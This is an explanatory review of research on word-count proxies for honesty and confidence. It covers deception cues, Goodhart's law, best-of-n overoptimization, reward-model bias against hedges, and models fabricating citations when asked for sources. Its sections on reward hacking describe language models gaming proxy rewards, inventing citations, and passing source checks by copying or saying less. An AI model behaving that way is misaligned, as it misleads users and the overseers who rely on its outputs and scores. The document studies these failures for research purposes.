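### Pronouns and words of certainty

Other word counts have the same problem. A common theory is that liars say "I" and "my" less often to distance themselves from what they say. In *Text Analysis in Adversarial Settings*, Gröndahl and Asokan (2019) reviewed earlier research and found four studies linking deception to fewer first-person pronouns and five linking it to more. They suggest that liars can have reasons for either. Someone writing about a hotel they never visited may say "I" less because a personal story is hard to make up, or more to give the impression of having been there.

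The second tendency may explain why fake hotel reviews referred to the writer more often, as the researcher Jeff Hancock told NPR. The fake reviews also contained less specific information about space. In the weekend study, however, truth-tellers said "I" more often than liars. A program that learned from the hotel reviews to treat "I" as a sign of lying would therefore be more likely to flag truth-tellers than liars in the weekend study.

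Theories about certainty are even harder to test because they can explain opposite results. Velutharambath and colleagues list earlier predictions that liars use more hedges, such as "possibly" and "maybe", and more words of certainty, such as "definitely" and "absolutely". Liars might hedge to avoid committing themselves or sound certain to be persuasive. Finding more of either kind of word is not strong evidence for a theory that allows for both.

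Gröndahl and Asokan found three studies in which certainty words were more common in deceptive texts, and seven in which deceptive texts were more general or less specific. This gives more support for linking honesty to detail than to doubt. But their tally leaves out cues reported by fewer than three studies, and it doesn't count the studies that looked for a cue and found nothing. They conclude that no stylistic sign of lying holds across different subjects.

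### Honest speakers, accurate texts and language models

Even a perfect test of honesty would not show whether a text is accurate. A liar may also surround one invention with true facts. Velutharambath and colleagues give the example of someone who correctly describes the Colosseum as an ancient amphitheater in Rome, then claims that their family owns a secret passage into it. Naming the Colosseum and Rome raises the text's entity density but is no evidence that the passage exists.

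Someone can also deceive without saying anything false. In an example from Gröndahl and Asokan, Bob asks where Jim is, and Alice says she saw him in the cafeteria. Her answer names a specific place and would pass a fact check, but she also saw Jim leave and wants Bob to think he is still there.

Language models can confuse accuracy with honesty when they judge people's writing. Velutharambath and colleagues told several models to consider what the writer believed, not just whether the claims were true. With a simple prompt, the models still labeled most of the new arguments honest, and their explanations often relied on factual correctness.

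The theories about liars are even less likely to hold for language models. A person who went to Café Nord remembers the evening, while a liar has to imagine it. A model never has such a memory. It may have read about the café in its training data or in a document, and recalling a fact could affect its wording differently from inventing one. But reality monitoring gives no reason to think the recalled version would contain more names.

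Inventing a believable friend, film and bus time also takes a person some thought, but a language model can write "Ingrid Dahl" about as easily as "a friend". A human liar who names a friend risks someone calling her. A model has no alibi to protect, though its training could reward or penalize details that people can check. Its use of names might then reflect what its judges liked more than whether it was being honest.

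Researchers could test this with Ren and colleagues' method, which gives some evidence of what a model believes. If a model's lies contained fewer named entities than its honest answers to the same requests, named-entity density would be some sign of honesty in that model. Researchers would then need to repeat the test on other topics and models, because the results for people varied so much between kinds of text.

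## Why does a measure weaken when someone optimizes for it?

A measure weakens under optimization because some ways of raising the score don't improve the quality it is meant to measure. How much it weakens depends on how the score is raised. An editor who picks the highest-scoring of many ordinary texts will usually get a somewhat better one, but a writer who adds hedges or references to a finished text may not improve it at all.

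In a 1975 paper on monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control. The best-known wording, the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," is too strong as a general rule. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues more carefully that even if a proxy correlates with a goal in ordinary conditions, maximizing the proxy may not maximize the goal, though not every proxy becomes harmful.

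### Four kinds of failure

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways optimization can break the relation between a measure and its target. These often occur together.

In the simplest case, called regressional, anyone who selects for a high score also selects for whatever error raised it. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players by height alone. Similarly, the essay with the most citations is probably better supported than average, but it may lead partly because many people have written about its topic. Every imperfect measure has this problem, though an editor who knows how large the errors usually are can allow for them.

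Extremal failure happens when optimization pushes a measure beyond the range in which anyone observed its relation to what it is meant to measure. For example, adding a second hedge may make a sentence sound less certain, but by the tenth the sentence may sound like a joke. Manheim and Garrabrant compare this to an instrument that reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed for.

In the causal kind, someone changes the measured value directly instead of using it to select. For example, a teacher can change students' grades without teaching them anything, and a writer can insert "perhaps" without becoming less sure.

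Adversarial failure involves another person with different goals. A liar who learns that investigators count names can mention a few more friends. Manheim and Garrabrant cite the story, possibly untrue, that people in colonial India began breeding cobras after British officials offered a reward for dead ones.

### Choosing the highest-scoring text

Suppose an editor has many drafts and keeps the one with the highest score. Let M be the proxy score and G the target quality, both on scales with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and let r be their correlation. If the two are jointly normal (the two-variable version of the bell curve), then

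G = rM + √(1 − r²) Z,

where Z is an error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 that is independent of M. The error averages zero at every score, so texts with a proxy score of u have an average target quality of r × u.

The highest of 100 random scores from a normal distribution is, on average, about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. If the proxy and the target have a correlation of r = 0.4, the text with the highest proxy score will be, on average, only 0.4 × 2.5 = 1.0 standard deviation above the mean on the target. Roughly one text in seven chosen this way would still be worse than average on the target. But selection has helped, and choosing from more texts would help further.

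The correlation between score and quality still drops from 0.4 to about 0.13 among the top 1% of texts by score, because their scores are close together and most of the remaining difference in quality is error. So a measure can be reasonably good for selecting the top texts but nearly useless for ranking them.

*Better Call Reward* (2026), a paper on training models for legal reasoning, tracks the correlation between proxy and true reward during training and treats a drift toward zero as a sign of Goodhart's law. But the correlation could also drift toward zero while quality is still rising. The paper also checks whether the proxy is rising faster than the true reward, a measure that is less likely to mislead in this way.

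All of this assumes that very large errors are extremely rare. In a heavy-tailed distribution they are more common, and a very high score is more likely to come from one huge error than from high quality. As a crude example, suppose one answer in 200 has a glitch that repeats one reference hundreds of times, giving it a higher citation count than any normal answer. Suppose also that glitched answers are of average quality and that r is 0.4 for the rest.

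| Answers to choose from | Average top score without glitches | Average quality without glitches | Average quality with glitches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| 30 | 2.04 | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.00 | 0.61 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.30 | 0.01 |

With 30 answers, there is an 86% chance that none has the glitch. With 1,000, at least one almost certainly does, and a glitched answer is selected. Selection then has no benefit, even though the selected answer has a higher citation count. If glitched answers were also worse than average, choosing from 1,000 would be worse than taking one at random.

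Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a general version of this. If the error is independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail, raising the required score eventually leaves quality no better than it would be without selection. If the error's tail is light enough and quality has no upper limit, quality instead rises without limit.

In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) call Goodhart's law weak when further optimization of a measure is useless and strong when it is harmful. They find only a very weak effect when the measure's errors are normally distributed. When the errors follow a power law, a common heavy-tailed pattern, quality can rise and then fall sharply. By their rough rule for that case, even a correlation of 0.9 between the measure and quality would justify narrowing the candidates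 only to the top 49%, and safely narrowing them to the top 1% would take a correlation of 0.99995. But the rule assumes that quality is spread evenly between fixed limits and that the errors do follow a power law.

Whether a word count's errors are heavy-tailed needs to be checked. A hedge rate can't exceed 100 per 100 words, so its errors are bounded, but a long text can contain any number of references or names. Kwa and colleagues tested two reward models and found scores that looked mostly light-tailed. They also note that a bounded reward prevents the catastrophic case. For example, an editor could cap the citation count at 20, so that an answer with more citations would score no higher than one with 20.

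### Adding the words without the doubt

Unlike selection, editing changes the texts themselves. If someone inserts "perhaps" into a sentence about the Orrvik bridge, the hedge count rises by one, but nobody's knowledge of the bridge changes. The formula above no longer applies, because it describes texts in which the writers' doubts produced some of the hedges. Manheim and Garrabrant call this metric manipulation.

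Whether the edit spoils the measure depends on what the count is meant to measure. The sentence does sound less certain, so the hedge count may still be a fair guide to expressed uncertainty, but intrinsic confidence becomes harder to infer.

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a hedge indicates that a model is unsure. It is the share of unsure answers that contain a hedge divided by the share of sure answers that do. Suppose a model hedges 60% of its unsure answers and 20% of its sure ones, for a ratio of 3. If training that rewards hedging raises both shares to 95%, the ratio falls to 1, and a hedge no longer helps a reader tell unsure answers from sure ones.

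| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Unsure answers with a hedge | 180 of 300 | 285 of 300 |
| Sure answers with a hedge | 140 of 700 | 665 of 700 |
| All answers with a hedge | 32% | 95% |
| Share of hedged answers that are unsure | 56% | 30% |
| Share of unhedged answers that are unsure | 18% | 30% |

A reader can no longer learn anything from whether an answer has a hedge, because the model is unsure of 30% of the answers with a hedge and 30% of those without. Someone watching only the hedge rate would wrongly think the model had become much more cautious.

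Training can make a model hedge more without making its hedges less informative. If training had raised the rates to 90% and 30%, the ratio would still be 3, and an unhedged answer would be a better sign of confidence than before. Hedges become less informative when training adds them regardless of doubt. Training a model to hedge when it is unsure therefore differs from training it to hedge, even if both raise the count.

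### Cheap and costly signals

According to economists, a signal stays informative under optimization if people who lack the quality it indicates find it much harder to produce. Most lexical proxies don't meet this condition. Writing "perhaps" is equally easy whether or not the writer has any doubt. Adding a reference is also easy, but finding a source that supports the claim takes searching and reading, and sometimes the writer has to give up the claim.

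Automated checks can make it a little harder to pass off invented citations. *Better Call Reward* describes a program that extracts citations to American court cases and checks whether the volume, year and page fall within the known range for the cited series of law reports. This catches careless inventions, but a made-up case with a believable page number would pass. The paper recommends the program only as a quick filter before a search of a legal database.

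Some measures work better when people know about them. In the insurance study mentioned earlier, telling claimants that checkable details would count in their favor made the measure more accurate, even though it encouraged them to optimize for it. Accuracy improved because checkable details are hard to fake.

### Companies that expect a machine to read their reports

There is good evidence that people have adjusted their language to a published word list. In 2011 the finance researchers Tim Loughran and Bill McDonald published lists for measuring the tone of financial documents, including a list of negative words. An investor's program could then count the listed words in thousands of company filings.

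In *How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening*, Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2023) examined whether companies responded. They estimated how much machine readership each company could expect for its filings, based on how often programs downloaded them and how much of the company's stock belonged to investors equipped to use AI. They then ran an event study, comparing companies' behavior before and after the lists were published. Higher expected machine readership went with a decrease in negative tone, as measured by the lists. A second event study, of the 2018 release of BERT, a language model that can also classify the tone of a text, supported the same explanation.

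The case is convincing because the drop in negative words was tied both to the arrival of a new measuring tool and to how many machines were reading. Companies might also use fewer negative words when business is good, but that would not explain this pattern. The companies were not a random sample, however, and those with many machine readers may differ from others in ways that also affect how they write.

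Companies' incentives also fit this explanation. Cao and colleagues found a stronger relationship in companies with more to gain, such as those needing outside financing, and in those with less to lose, such as those at lower risk of lawsuits. A misleading tone is easy to produce, but the risk of being sued over it may deter companies. The findings on BERT suggest that replacing a word list with a language model doesn't remove the incentive, since companies can adapt to either.

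### Reward hacking

A language model can learn to game a measure without anyone intending it, because training makes high-scoring answers more likely regardless of why they score well. Researchers call this reward hacking. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) describes it as optimizing an imperfect proxy in a way that leads to poor performance on the true reward.

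They call a proxy "hackable" if this could happen, meaning that there are two ways of behaving, A and B, such that A scores higher on the proxy and B scores higher on the true reward. In their example, someone wants a robot to clean three rooms and values each room equally. Rewarding the robot for the attic and the bedroom is not hackable, because no higher-scoring choice cleans fewer rooms. Rewarding it only for the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms. Citation count is also hackable, because of the two answers about the Orrvik bridge, the one with eight citations had half the citation recall of the one with three.

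This standard is very demanding. Skalse and colleagues prove that if a model may choose among behaviors at random, with any probabilities, no useful proxy meets the standard unless it ranks behaviors exactly as the true reward does. But a hackable proxy may still do no harm in practice. They cite an earlier study that optimized hand-made proxies in nine settings and found reward hacking in five.

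*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking in a way that is closer to what a developer would worry about. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under ordinary behavior, and optimizing the proxy must leave the true reward lower than it was at the start. By that definition, choosing the highest-scoring of 100 texts in the jointly normal case is not reward hacking, because quality rises by one standard deviation.

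### When more optimization makes answers worse

The classic measurements come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human judgments would have been too expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained smaller proxy models on its choices between pairs of answers. They then optimized against the proxies with best-of-n, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, and with reinforcement learning, which changes the model that writes the answers.

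With both methods, the gold score rose at first and later fell while the proxy score kept rising. Gao and colleagues plotted it against d, the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the distribution of answers had moved from the original model's. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, so choosing the best of 100 gives a d of about 1.9. The curves that fitted were

- gold score = d(α − βd) for best-of-n, and
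- gold score = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning,

where α describes the early gains and β the later losses. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and is back where it started at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues proposed it from data with n up to 1,000, and it went on to predict the results for n up to 60,000. Larger proxy models had a smaller β, so they could take more optimization before quality fell.

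Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to extremal failure. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy model may score length ever more highly, and optimization then produces answers far longer than any in that data. A proxy model could come to score citations or hedges too highly in the same way. Ordinary noise can't explain the decline, because in the jointly normal case the target always rises with the proxy. The gold model is itself an imperfect copy of human judgment, and the experiment leaves out that source of error.

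More recent research has focused on best-of-n. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare it to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value. Their remedy, "hedging", is to limit how hard one optimizes, either by using a smaller n or by choosing among the n answers at random with better odds for higher scores. This is unrelated to hedging in the sense of cautious wording. In one test, the proxy was wrong only about the top 5% of 60,000 answers, yet from around n = 50, well-tuned hedging gave a true reward about 10% higher than always taking the top-scoring answer.

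To tune n, Khalaf and colleagues need a sample of true scores and a curve of average true quality against n that has a single turning point. They present a theorem that best-of-n always has at most one turning point, whatever the true reward, but the theorem is too broad. Suppose an answer that outscores a share u of all answers on the proxy has quality u − u⁵⁰ + u⁵⁰⁰⁰. Quality then rises with the score, falls sharply in the top few percent and recovers at the very top. The average quality of the chosen answer is 0.48 for n = 1, 0.75 for n = 7, 0.18 for n = 500 and 0.51 for n = 5,000, so the curve turns twice. A single turning point is guaranteed if quality itself turns only once as the score rises. That may be a reasonable assumption for many proxies, but developers should check it.

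Accuracy can fall sharply when a reward model chooses from many answers. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) had a small Llama model write up to 512 answers to each question and used a reward model to choose one. On school mathematics, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% when the reward model chose from all 512 answers. On a set of hard reasoning tasks, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%.

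They then subtracted a penalty from the score of any answer that looked unlike the model's typical ones. With the penalty, accuracy in mathematics peaked at 82.6% and ended at 81.1%, and accuracy on the reasoning tasks fell from 18.5% to 11.0%. This supports the extremal explanation, because discouraging unusual answers removed much of the decline. On the reasoning tasks, choosing the most typical answer without using the reward model was the most accurate method, at 22.1% with 512 answers.

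## What happens to hedging when models are trained or prompted to change it?

Training and prompting can greatly change how often a model hedges, but the number of hedges doesn't show whether they fall on the doubtful answers. Hedges have usually become more informative when researchers asked or trained models to match their wording to their uncertainty. When a judge's ratings happened to favor hedged answers, one model learned to hedge nearly everything on two of three tests, so a hedge gave readers almost no information.

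### Preference data that worked against hedging

Chatbots in 2023 rarely expressed doubt unless asked to. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, traced this to preference training. They compared three versions of GPT-3: the original, one that OpenAI had fine-tuned on instructions, and one it had also trained on human preferences. Only the version trained on preferences used more boosters than hedges.

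They then searched four collections of comparisons used to train an open reward model. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of the texts that lost and 4.47% of the texts that won, so a text with a hedge lost about 53% of the time, which is a slight bias. Boosters were also a little more common in the losing texts (2.95% against 2.72%), which suggests that annotators disliked hedges but did not particularly like confident language.

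The reward model's bias was much stronger. Zhou and colleagues had it score openings to answers about capital cities, such as "I think it's". Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, boosted ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the 5.89-point gap between plain and hedged openings would give the plain one a 99.7% chance of being preferred. Training may have turned a slight tendency in the data into a strong one in the model. But the scores may exaggerate the bias, because the openings didn't name a capital and so were unlike the complete answers in the training data.

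Preference training can harm one expression of confidence while improving another. In a 2023 study cited by Ulmer and colleagues, preference training made token probabilities less calibrated but made the percentages that models stated more calibrated.

Removing hedges matters because readers take their absence as confidence. Zhou and colleagues had people play a trivia game with an AI helper, and the players relied on plain statements nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on statements with boosters. In another version, players got feedback after each of 50 rounds. During the first 20 rounds, some saw five wrong answers with boosters, while others saw five right answers with hedges. For the remaining 30 rounds, the helper's wording matched its correctness. Players who started with the overconfident helper averaged 86% in well-matched rounds, compared with 98% for those who started with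 the underconfident one. Each version had only 25 players, but the result suggests that overconfident wording does more lasting harm than underconfident wording.

### Judges that mark down hedged answers

Newer reward models have the same bias. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, including the one that Zhou and colleagues had used. All five tended to score a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it followed the words "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". When the hedge came before a right answer, the models' accuracy at choosing that answer over a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6%.

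The reward models did contain some information about which answers were doubtful. Fein and colleagues subtracted a model's average internal activity on direct answers from its average on hedged ones, then reduced or removed that difference before the model calculated its score. After this correction, every model preferred direct wording on questions where it had ranked the answers correctly and hedged wording where it had not.

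General language models used as judges can show a similar bias. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) describes EMBER, a benchmark made from answers that people had already marked right or wrong. The researchers added a hedge or a booster to each answer without changing its content, then had five models mark it against a reference answer. The table shows how many of 844 right answers each judge accepted.

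| Judge | Plain | With a booster | With a hedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 95.0% | 90.1% | 47.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.8% | 94.4% | 91.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.6% | 77.9% | 77.4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.5% | 86.5% | 88.5% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 91.2% | 73.7% |

GPT-4o rejected many more right answers once they contained a hedge, while GPT-4 Turbo accepted slightly more. The effect also varied with the set of answers, and GPT-4o's acceptance rate fell by only 6.6 points on a second set, written by Bing's chatbot. Human markers' accuracy hardly changed with the wording. They correctly judged 87.3% of plain answers, 87.3% of boosted ones and 87.0% of hedged ones, though each figure comes from only 100 answers.

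A bias against hedges can make a judge look better than it is. Llama 3 8B correctly rejected 46.8% of wrong answers without hedges and 87.2% with them, so its accuracy would rise on a test made up mostly of wrong answers. The bias can also reverse a ranking. Llama 3 70B chose the stronger of two GPT models 58.6% of the time, but adding hedges to the stronger model's answers lowered that to 22.8%.

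A grader that ignores wording gives a model no reason to hedge well. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know". A model with a 20% chance of being right earns 0.2 points on average by guessing and nothing by saying "I don't know". If it guesses, adding "perhaps" doesn't change its score. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) notes that a reward for correctness alone doesn't depend on stated confidence either. Taking away a point for each wrong answer would make guessing worthwhile only above a 50% chance of success. That would encourage a model to decline doubtful questions, but it still wouldn't encourage the model to hedge when it answers them.

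### Demanding a straight answer

A user can remove most hedges with a short demand. In *Demands Are All You Need* (2026), an experiment posted on the forum LessWrong, three small commercial models answered 50 factual questions and 50 questions of opinion. Each question appeared in three versions: alone, with an invitation to share caveats, and with the demand "I need a straight answer. No maybes, no qualifiers, just tell me." GPT-4o mini scored the hedging in each answer from 0 (none) to 4 (excessive).

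| Questions | Caveats invited | Question alone | Straight answer demanded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | 0.81 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Opinion | 2.38 | 1.59 | 0.43 |

The paper attributes the drop in hedging to how commanding the prompt was. But "no maybes, no qualifiers" is close to an explicit ban on hedging, so the models may have just followed an instruction. Either way, the hedge count changed even though the prompt added no information about the questions.

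The experiment can't show whether the demand removed useful warnings or empty ones, because it didn't measure correctness and the answers to its factual questions, such as who wrote *Hamlet*, were hardly in doubt. One response suggests that the demand sometimes removed warnings the model would otherwise have given. Claude Haiku 4.5 replied that eating meat is unethical, then added that this straight answer was misleading because it had left out the qualifiers on request.

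### Ratings that taught a model to hedge

Preference training can also encourage hedging. *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (Liang, Hartvigsen and colleagues, 2026) studied models that answer questions about images, starting with a public collection of answers that GPT-4V had rated. When paired answers were similar in length, the preferred ones contained 1.48 times as many hedges as the rejected ones. The share with at least one hedge differed less, at 60.6% of preferred answers and 55.5% of rejected ones.

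They then trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on preferences from these ratings using direct preference optimization, which makes the preferred answer in each pair more probable relative to the rejected one, without a separate reward model. Hedges increased on all three tests, although nobody deliberately rewarded them.

| Test | Answers with a hedge | Total hedges | Answers naming an absent object |
|---|---|---|---|
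| AMBER | 79% → 98% | 1,413 → 3,075 | 35.6% → 32.7% |
| Object HalBench | 77% → 100% | 441 → 1,046 | 52.7% → 43.7% |
| MMHal-Bench | 11% → 55% | 20 → 142 | not measured |

Accuracy improved modestly, so the training did more than change the style. The same kind of training slightly increased errors in another model, InternVL3-8B, for which the paper gives no hedge counts.

The paper reports hedges and errors separately, which leaves open whether the hedges fell on the errors. But the totals limit how well the presence of a hedge could have separated good answers from bad ones. For a yes-or-no signal,

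AUROC = 0.5 + (share of wrong answers hedged − share of right answers hedged) / 2.

In the best case, where every unhedged answer was right, the AUROC on AMBER would have been 0.66 before training and 0.51 after it. On Object HalBench, the maximum fell from 0.74 to 0.50, which is no better than guessing. On MMHal-Bench, about half the answers contained hedges after training, so the hedges could have marked the errors better than before, but the paper doesn't test whether they did.

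These limits apply to whole answers. A picture description may mention ten objects and hedge only the doubtful one, and that hedge would still be useful. The count also includes "slightly" and "relatively", which often express degree rather than doubt.

Ratings favored hedges here, while other judges marked them down, possibly because the tasks differed. EMBER's judges compared a short answer with a reference, while a judge of image descriptions has to find claims that the picture doesn't support, and "there appears to be a bottle" is a weaker claim than "there is a bottle". Liang and colleagues tested newer judges by adding hedges to 96 answers, and scores from Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 all rose by 0.17 to 0.20 points. But the edits also added a stock opening and a sentence of filler, so hedges may not have caused the increase.

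Hedging was not necessary for the gain in accuracy. Liang and colleagues also labeled pairs with a score for how much of the model's internal activity in response to an answer also occurs in response to the image. Answers preferred by this score had almost the same number of hedges as rejected ones (a ratio of 1.02). Training on these labels cut the share of Object HalBench answers that named an absent object to 18.7%, though on AMBER the model also mentioned fewer of the objects that were present.

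### A preference for politeness that brought hedges with it

A reward model can become sensitive to hedges even when its developers train it for something else. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, Puri and Prakash (2026) trained reward models to prefer harmful advice, to see how far the preference would spread. As a control, they trained another on 1,000 pairs of sound medical answers in which the more polite answer was always marked as preferred.

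The polite answers had 37% more hedges. On a separate set of answers, the correlation between the reward model's preference and the difference in hedges rose from 0.07 before this training to 0.26 after it. The control also came to prefer harmful advice in 9.5% of pairs, up from none. Puri and Prakash suggest that hedges may be the cause, because the harmful answers in that set contained more of them.

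The evidence for this explanation is limited. The polite answers were also 29% longer, and 41% of them contained an exclamation mark, while none of the others did. Any of these features, or politeness itself, could have affected what the reward model learned. The study shows a change in scoring, but Puri and Prakash didn't use the reward model to train a language model, so they didn't test whether a model's writing would change too.

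### Asking models to hedge when they are unsure

Prompts that ask for hedges only where there is doubt have had better results. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* tested one by comparing how confident the answers sounded with whether they were correct. To score how confident an answer sounded, the researchers had people rate 10,000 sentences from 0 to 100 and trained a small model on some of the ratings. On other sentences, the model was typically off by about 7 points, compared with about 14 for GPT-5. The test used only sentences on which several raters roughly agreed, so the error would probably be larger on more ambiguous wording.

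The table gives results on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions. Here, AUROC is the chance that a right answer sounds more confident than a wrong one.

| Model | Calibration error, ordinary prompt | Calibration error, told to hedge if unsure | AUROC, ordinary prompt | AUROC, told to hedge if unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.542 | 0.196 | 0.616 | 0.818 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.700 | 0.434 | 0.545 | 0.714 |
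| GPT-5 mini | 0.484 | 0.342 | 0.759 | 0.808 |
| GPT-5 | 0.471 | 0.467 | 0.504 | 0.528 |

Lower calibration error alone would be weak evidence, because a model that gets most questions wrong can reduce the error by sounding less sure about everything. The rise in AUROC is more convincing because uniform hedging can't produce it. But the researchers counted refusals as zero-confidence answers when calculating AUROC, so some of the improvement may come from models saying "I don't know" more often instead of hedging more accurately. GPT-5 barely changed, although the paper reports that its hedges became more reliable when it reasoned longer before answering.

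### Training the wording to match the doubt

The same researchers also trained Qwen3-8B to hedge without being asked. They sampled ten answers to each of 200 questions and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. They sorted the questions into five levels of uncertainty and, for each question, collected 40 sentences that stronger models had written to match its level. They then trained Qwen3-8B to reproduce these 8,000 sentences.

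| Qwen3-8B | SimpleQA calibration error | SimpleQA AUROC | NQ-Open calibration error | NQ-Open AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 0.778 | 0.479 | 0.440 | 0.501 |
| Told to hedge if unsure | 0.715 | 0.663 | 0.407 | 0.565 |
| After training, ordinary prompt | 0.755 | 0.577 | 0.284 | 0.733 |

On NQ-Open, which has easier questions, both measures improved greatly. On SimpleQA, calibration hardly changed, and the prompt worked better than the training. The model had apparently not learned to express the variation among its repeated answers in its wording. That variation, which served as the training signal, had an AUROC of 0.749 on SimpleQA, so the signal itself was not the problem.

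Eikema and colleagues trained models on their own answers after another model had rewritten them to express how confident the original model was. For each of 5,654 questions, the researchers sampled ten answers and gave each a confidence equal to the share of the other nine that didn't contradict it. Suppose seven answers name Marta Lind as the designer of the Orrvik bridge and three name Eide. A Lind answer agrees with six of the other nine, so its confidence is 0.67, and an Eide answer agrees with two, so its confidence is 0.22. The rewriting model would use the researchers' table of phrases to turn these into "It is likely that Marta Lind designed the bridge" and "It is unlikely that Eide designed the bridge".

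They measured the result with the faithfulness score of Yona and colleagues, on which a model that always sounds sure gets 0.5.

| Model | Ordinary prompt | Told to express uncertainty | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.79 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.78 |

The gains carried over to two other sets of questions, where OLMo 2 13B scored 0.76 and 0.77. Its accuracy fell slightly, from 23.6% to 21.9% on the original set and by 3.3 and 0.4 points on the others. A different set of phrases worked equally well.

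Faithfulness is not calibration, and Eikema and colleagues acknowledge that a trained model can still be confidently wrong. The score also assumes that readers share the table's scale, since the judge used the same phrases and probabilities as the training data. Some of the trained model's wording is strange. When asked who directed the film *Two of Us*, it answered that it was "unlikely" that Bryan Elsley did, which sounds more like a denial than a best guess. About a third of its answers used "impossible".

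### Rewarding hedges and rewarding a match

These two kinds of training can look alike if we only count phrases. After training on GPT-4V's ratings, 98% of LLaVA's answers on AMBER contained a hedge. After Eikema and colleagues' training, about 99% of OLMo 2 13B's answers contained a phrase from the table. Knowing that an answer contains a phrase is almost useless in both cases, but in OLMo's answers the choice between "likely" and "unlikely" follows the model's confidence.

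Training signals differ in how they treat a hedge on an answer the model is sure of. A rating that favors cautious wording can reward the hedge. Eikema and colleagues' examples pair such an answer with "certain", so the model learns not to hedge it. Other signals reward confidence that matches correctness, for example through proper scoring rules, which give the best expected score for an honest probability. If a model gives the same wrong date ten times, training based on consistency teaches it to say "certain", while training based on correctness teaches it to express doubt.

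None of the studies covered here directly rewards a hedge count and then measures calibration. *CEDAR-GRPO* (2026), a paper on training models to reason, uses a language model to count uncertainty markers in the models' reasoning, but for evaluation rather than as a reward. Liang and colleagues come closest. Their ratings favored hedges by accident, and hedging became near-universal on two of their tests, but they did not test whether the hedges marked the errors. The likelihood-ratio argument implies that rewarding hedges regardless of doubt would make them less informative. The near-universal hedging fits that, but none of these studies tested it directly.

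## What happens to citations when models are asked or rewarded to cite?

Asking a language model for citations can make it invent more of them, at least after post-training and when it has no search tool. Training with rewards based on source checks has made at least one research agent's citations support its claims better. But models can also pass such checks by copying their sources or saying less.

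### Asking for sources

*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) gave models 900 questions to answer from memory, divided equally among US federal court cases, scientific research and medicine. In each field, 100 questions called for a well-known source, 100 for an obscure one cited by 2 to 49 other works, and 100 for a source that does not exist. Naboulsi searched several databases for similar titles to make sure that nothing matched the nonexistent sources.

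Each model answered every question under four prompts:

- the question alone
- the question with a request for "at least two academic citations" in a standard format
- the question with permission to admit doubt, because "uncertainty is preferred over a wrong citation"
- the question with a request for at least three substantial paragraphs, which did not mention sources

The twelve open-weight models were checkpoints saved at different points in training, from three families (Tülu 3 in two sizes, and OLMo 2). Each family had a base model, trained only to predict text, and three later versions: one trained on example answers, one trained further on preferences, and the final release.

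A program looked up each citation in databases, and an LLM judge with web search reviewed those that the program could not confirm. An answer counted as fabricated if at least one of its citations was fabricated, and an answer without citations counted as clean.

| Models | Question alone | Citations requested | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 9.0% | 0.8% | −8.3 points |
| Post-trained | 34.2% | 73.7% | +39.5 points |

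The request therefore had opposite effects on post-trained and base models, and the 47.8-point difference between the effects was similar in all three fields. These figures are estimates from a statistical model, but the raw rates also rose from 39.5% to 68.9% in post-trained models and fell from 15.8% to 2.5% in base models.

The base models rarely cited anything and often ignored the request, so their low citation rates were not a sign of greater care. Across all four prompts, 5.3% of answers from OLMo 2's base model contained a citation, compared with 76.3% from its final version.

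Asking for citations might also lead to longer answers, which have more room for fabricated citations. The request for three paragraphs tested this. Post-trained models fabricated citations in 45.5% of their answers to that request, 28.4 percentage points less than when the prompt requested citations, so length explains only part of the rise. The size of this difference is less certain than its direction. The database program had accepted some fabricated citations as real, and Naboulsi had the judge recheck many of them. Without the corrections from that recheck, the difference is 12.6 points.

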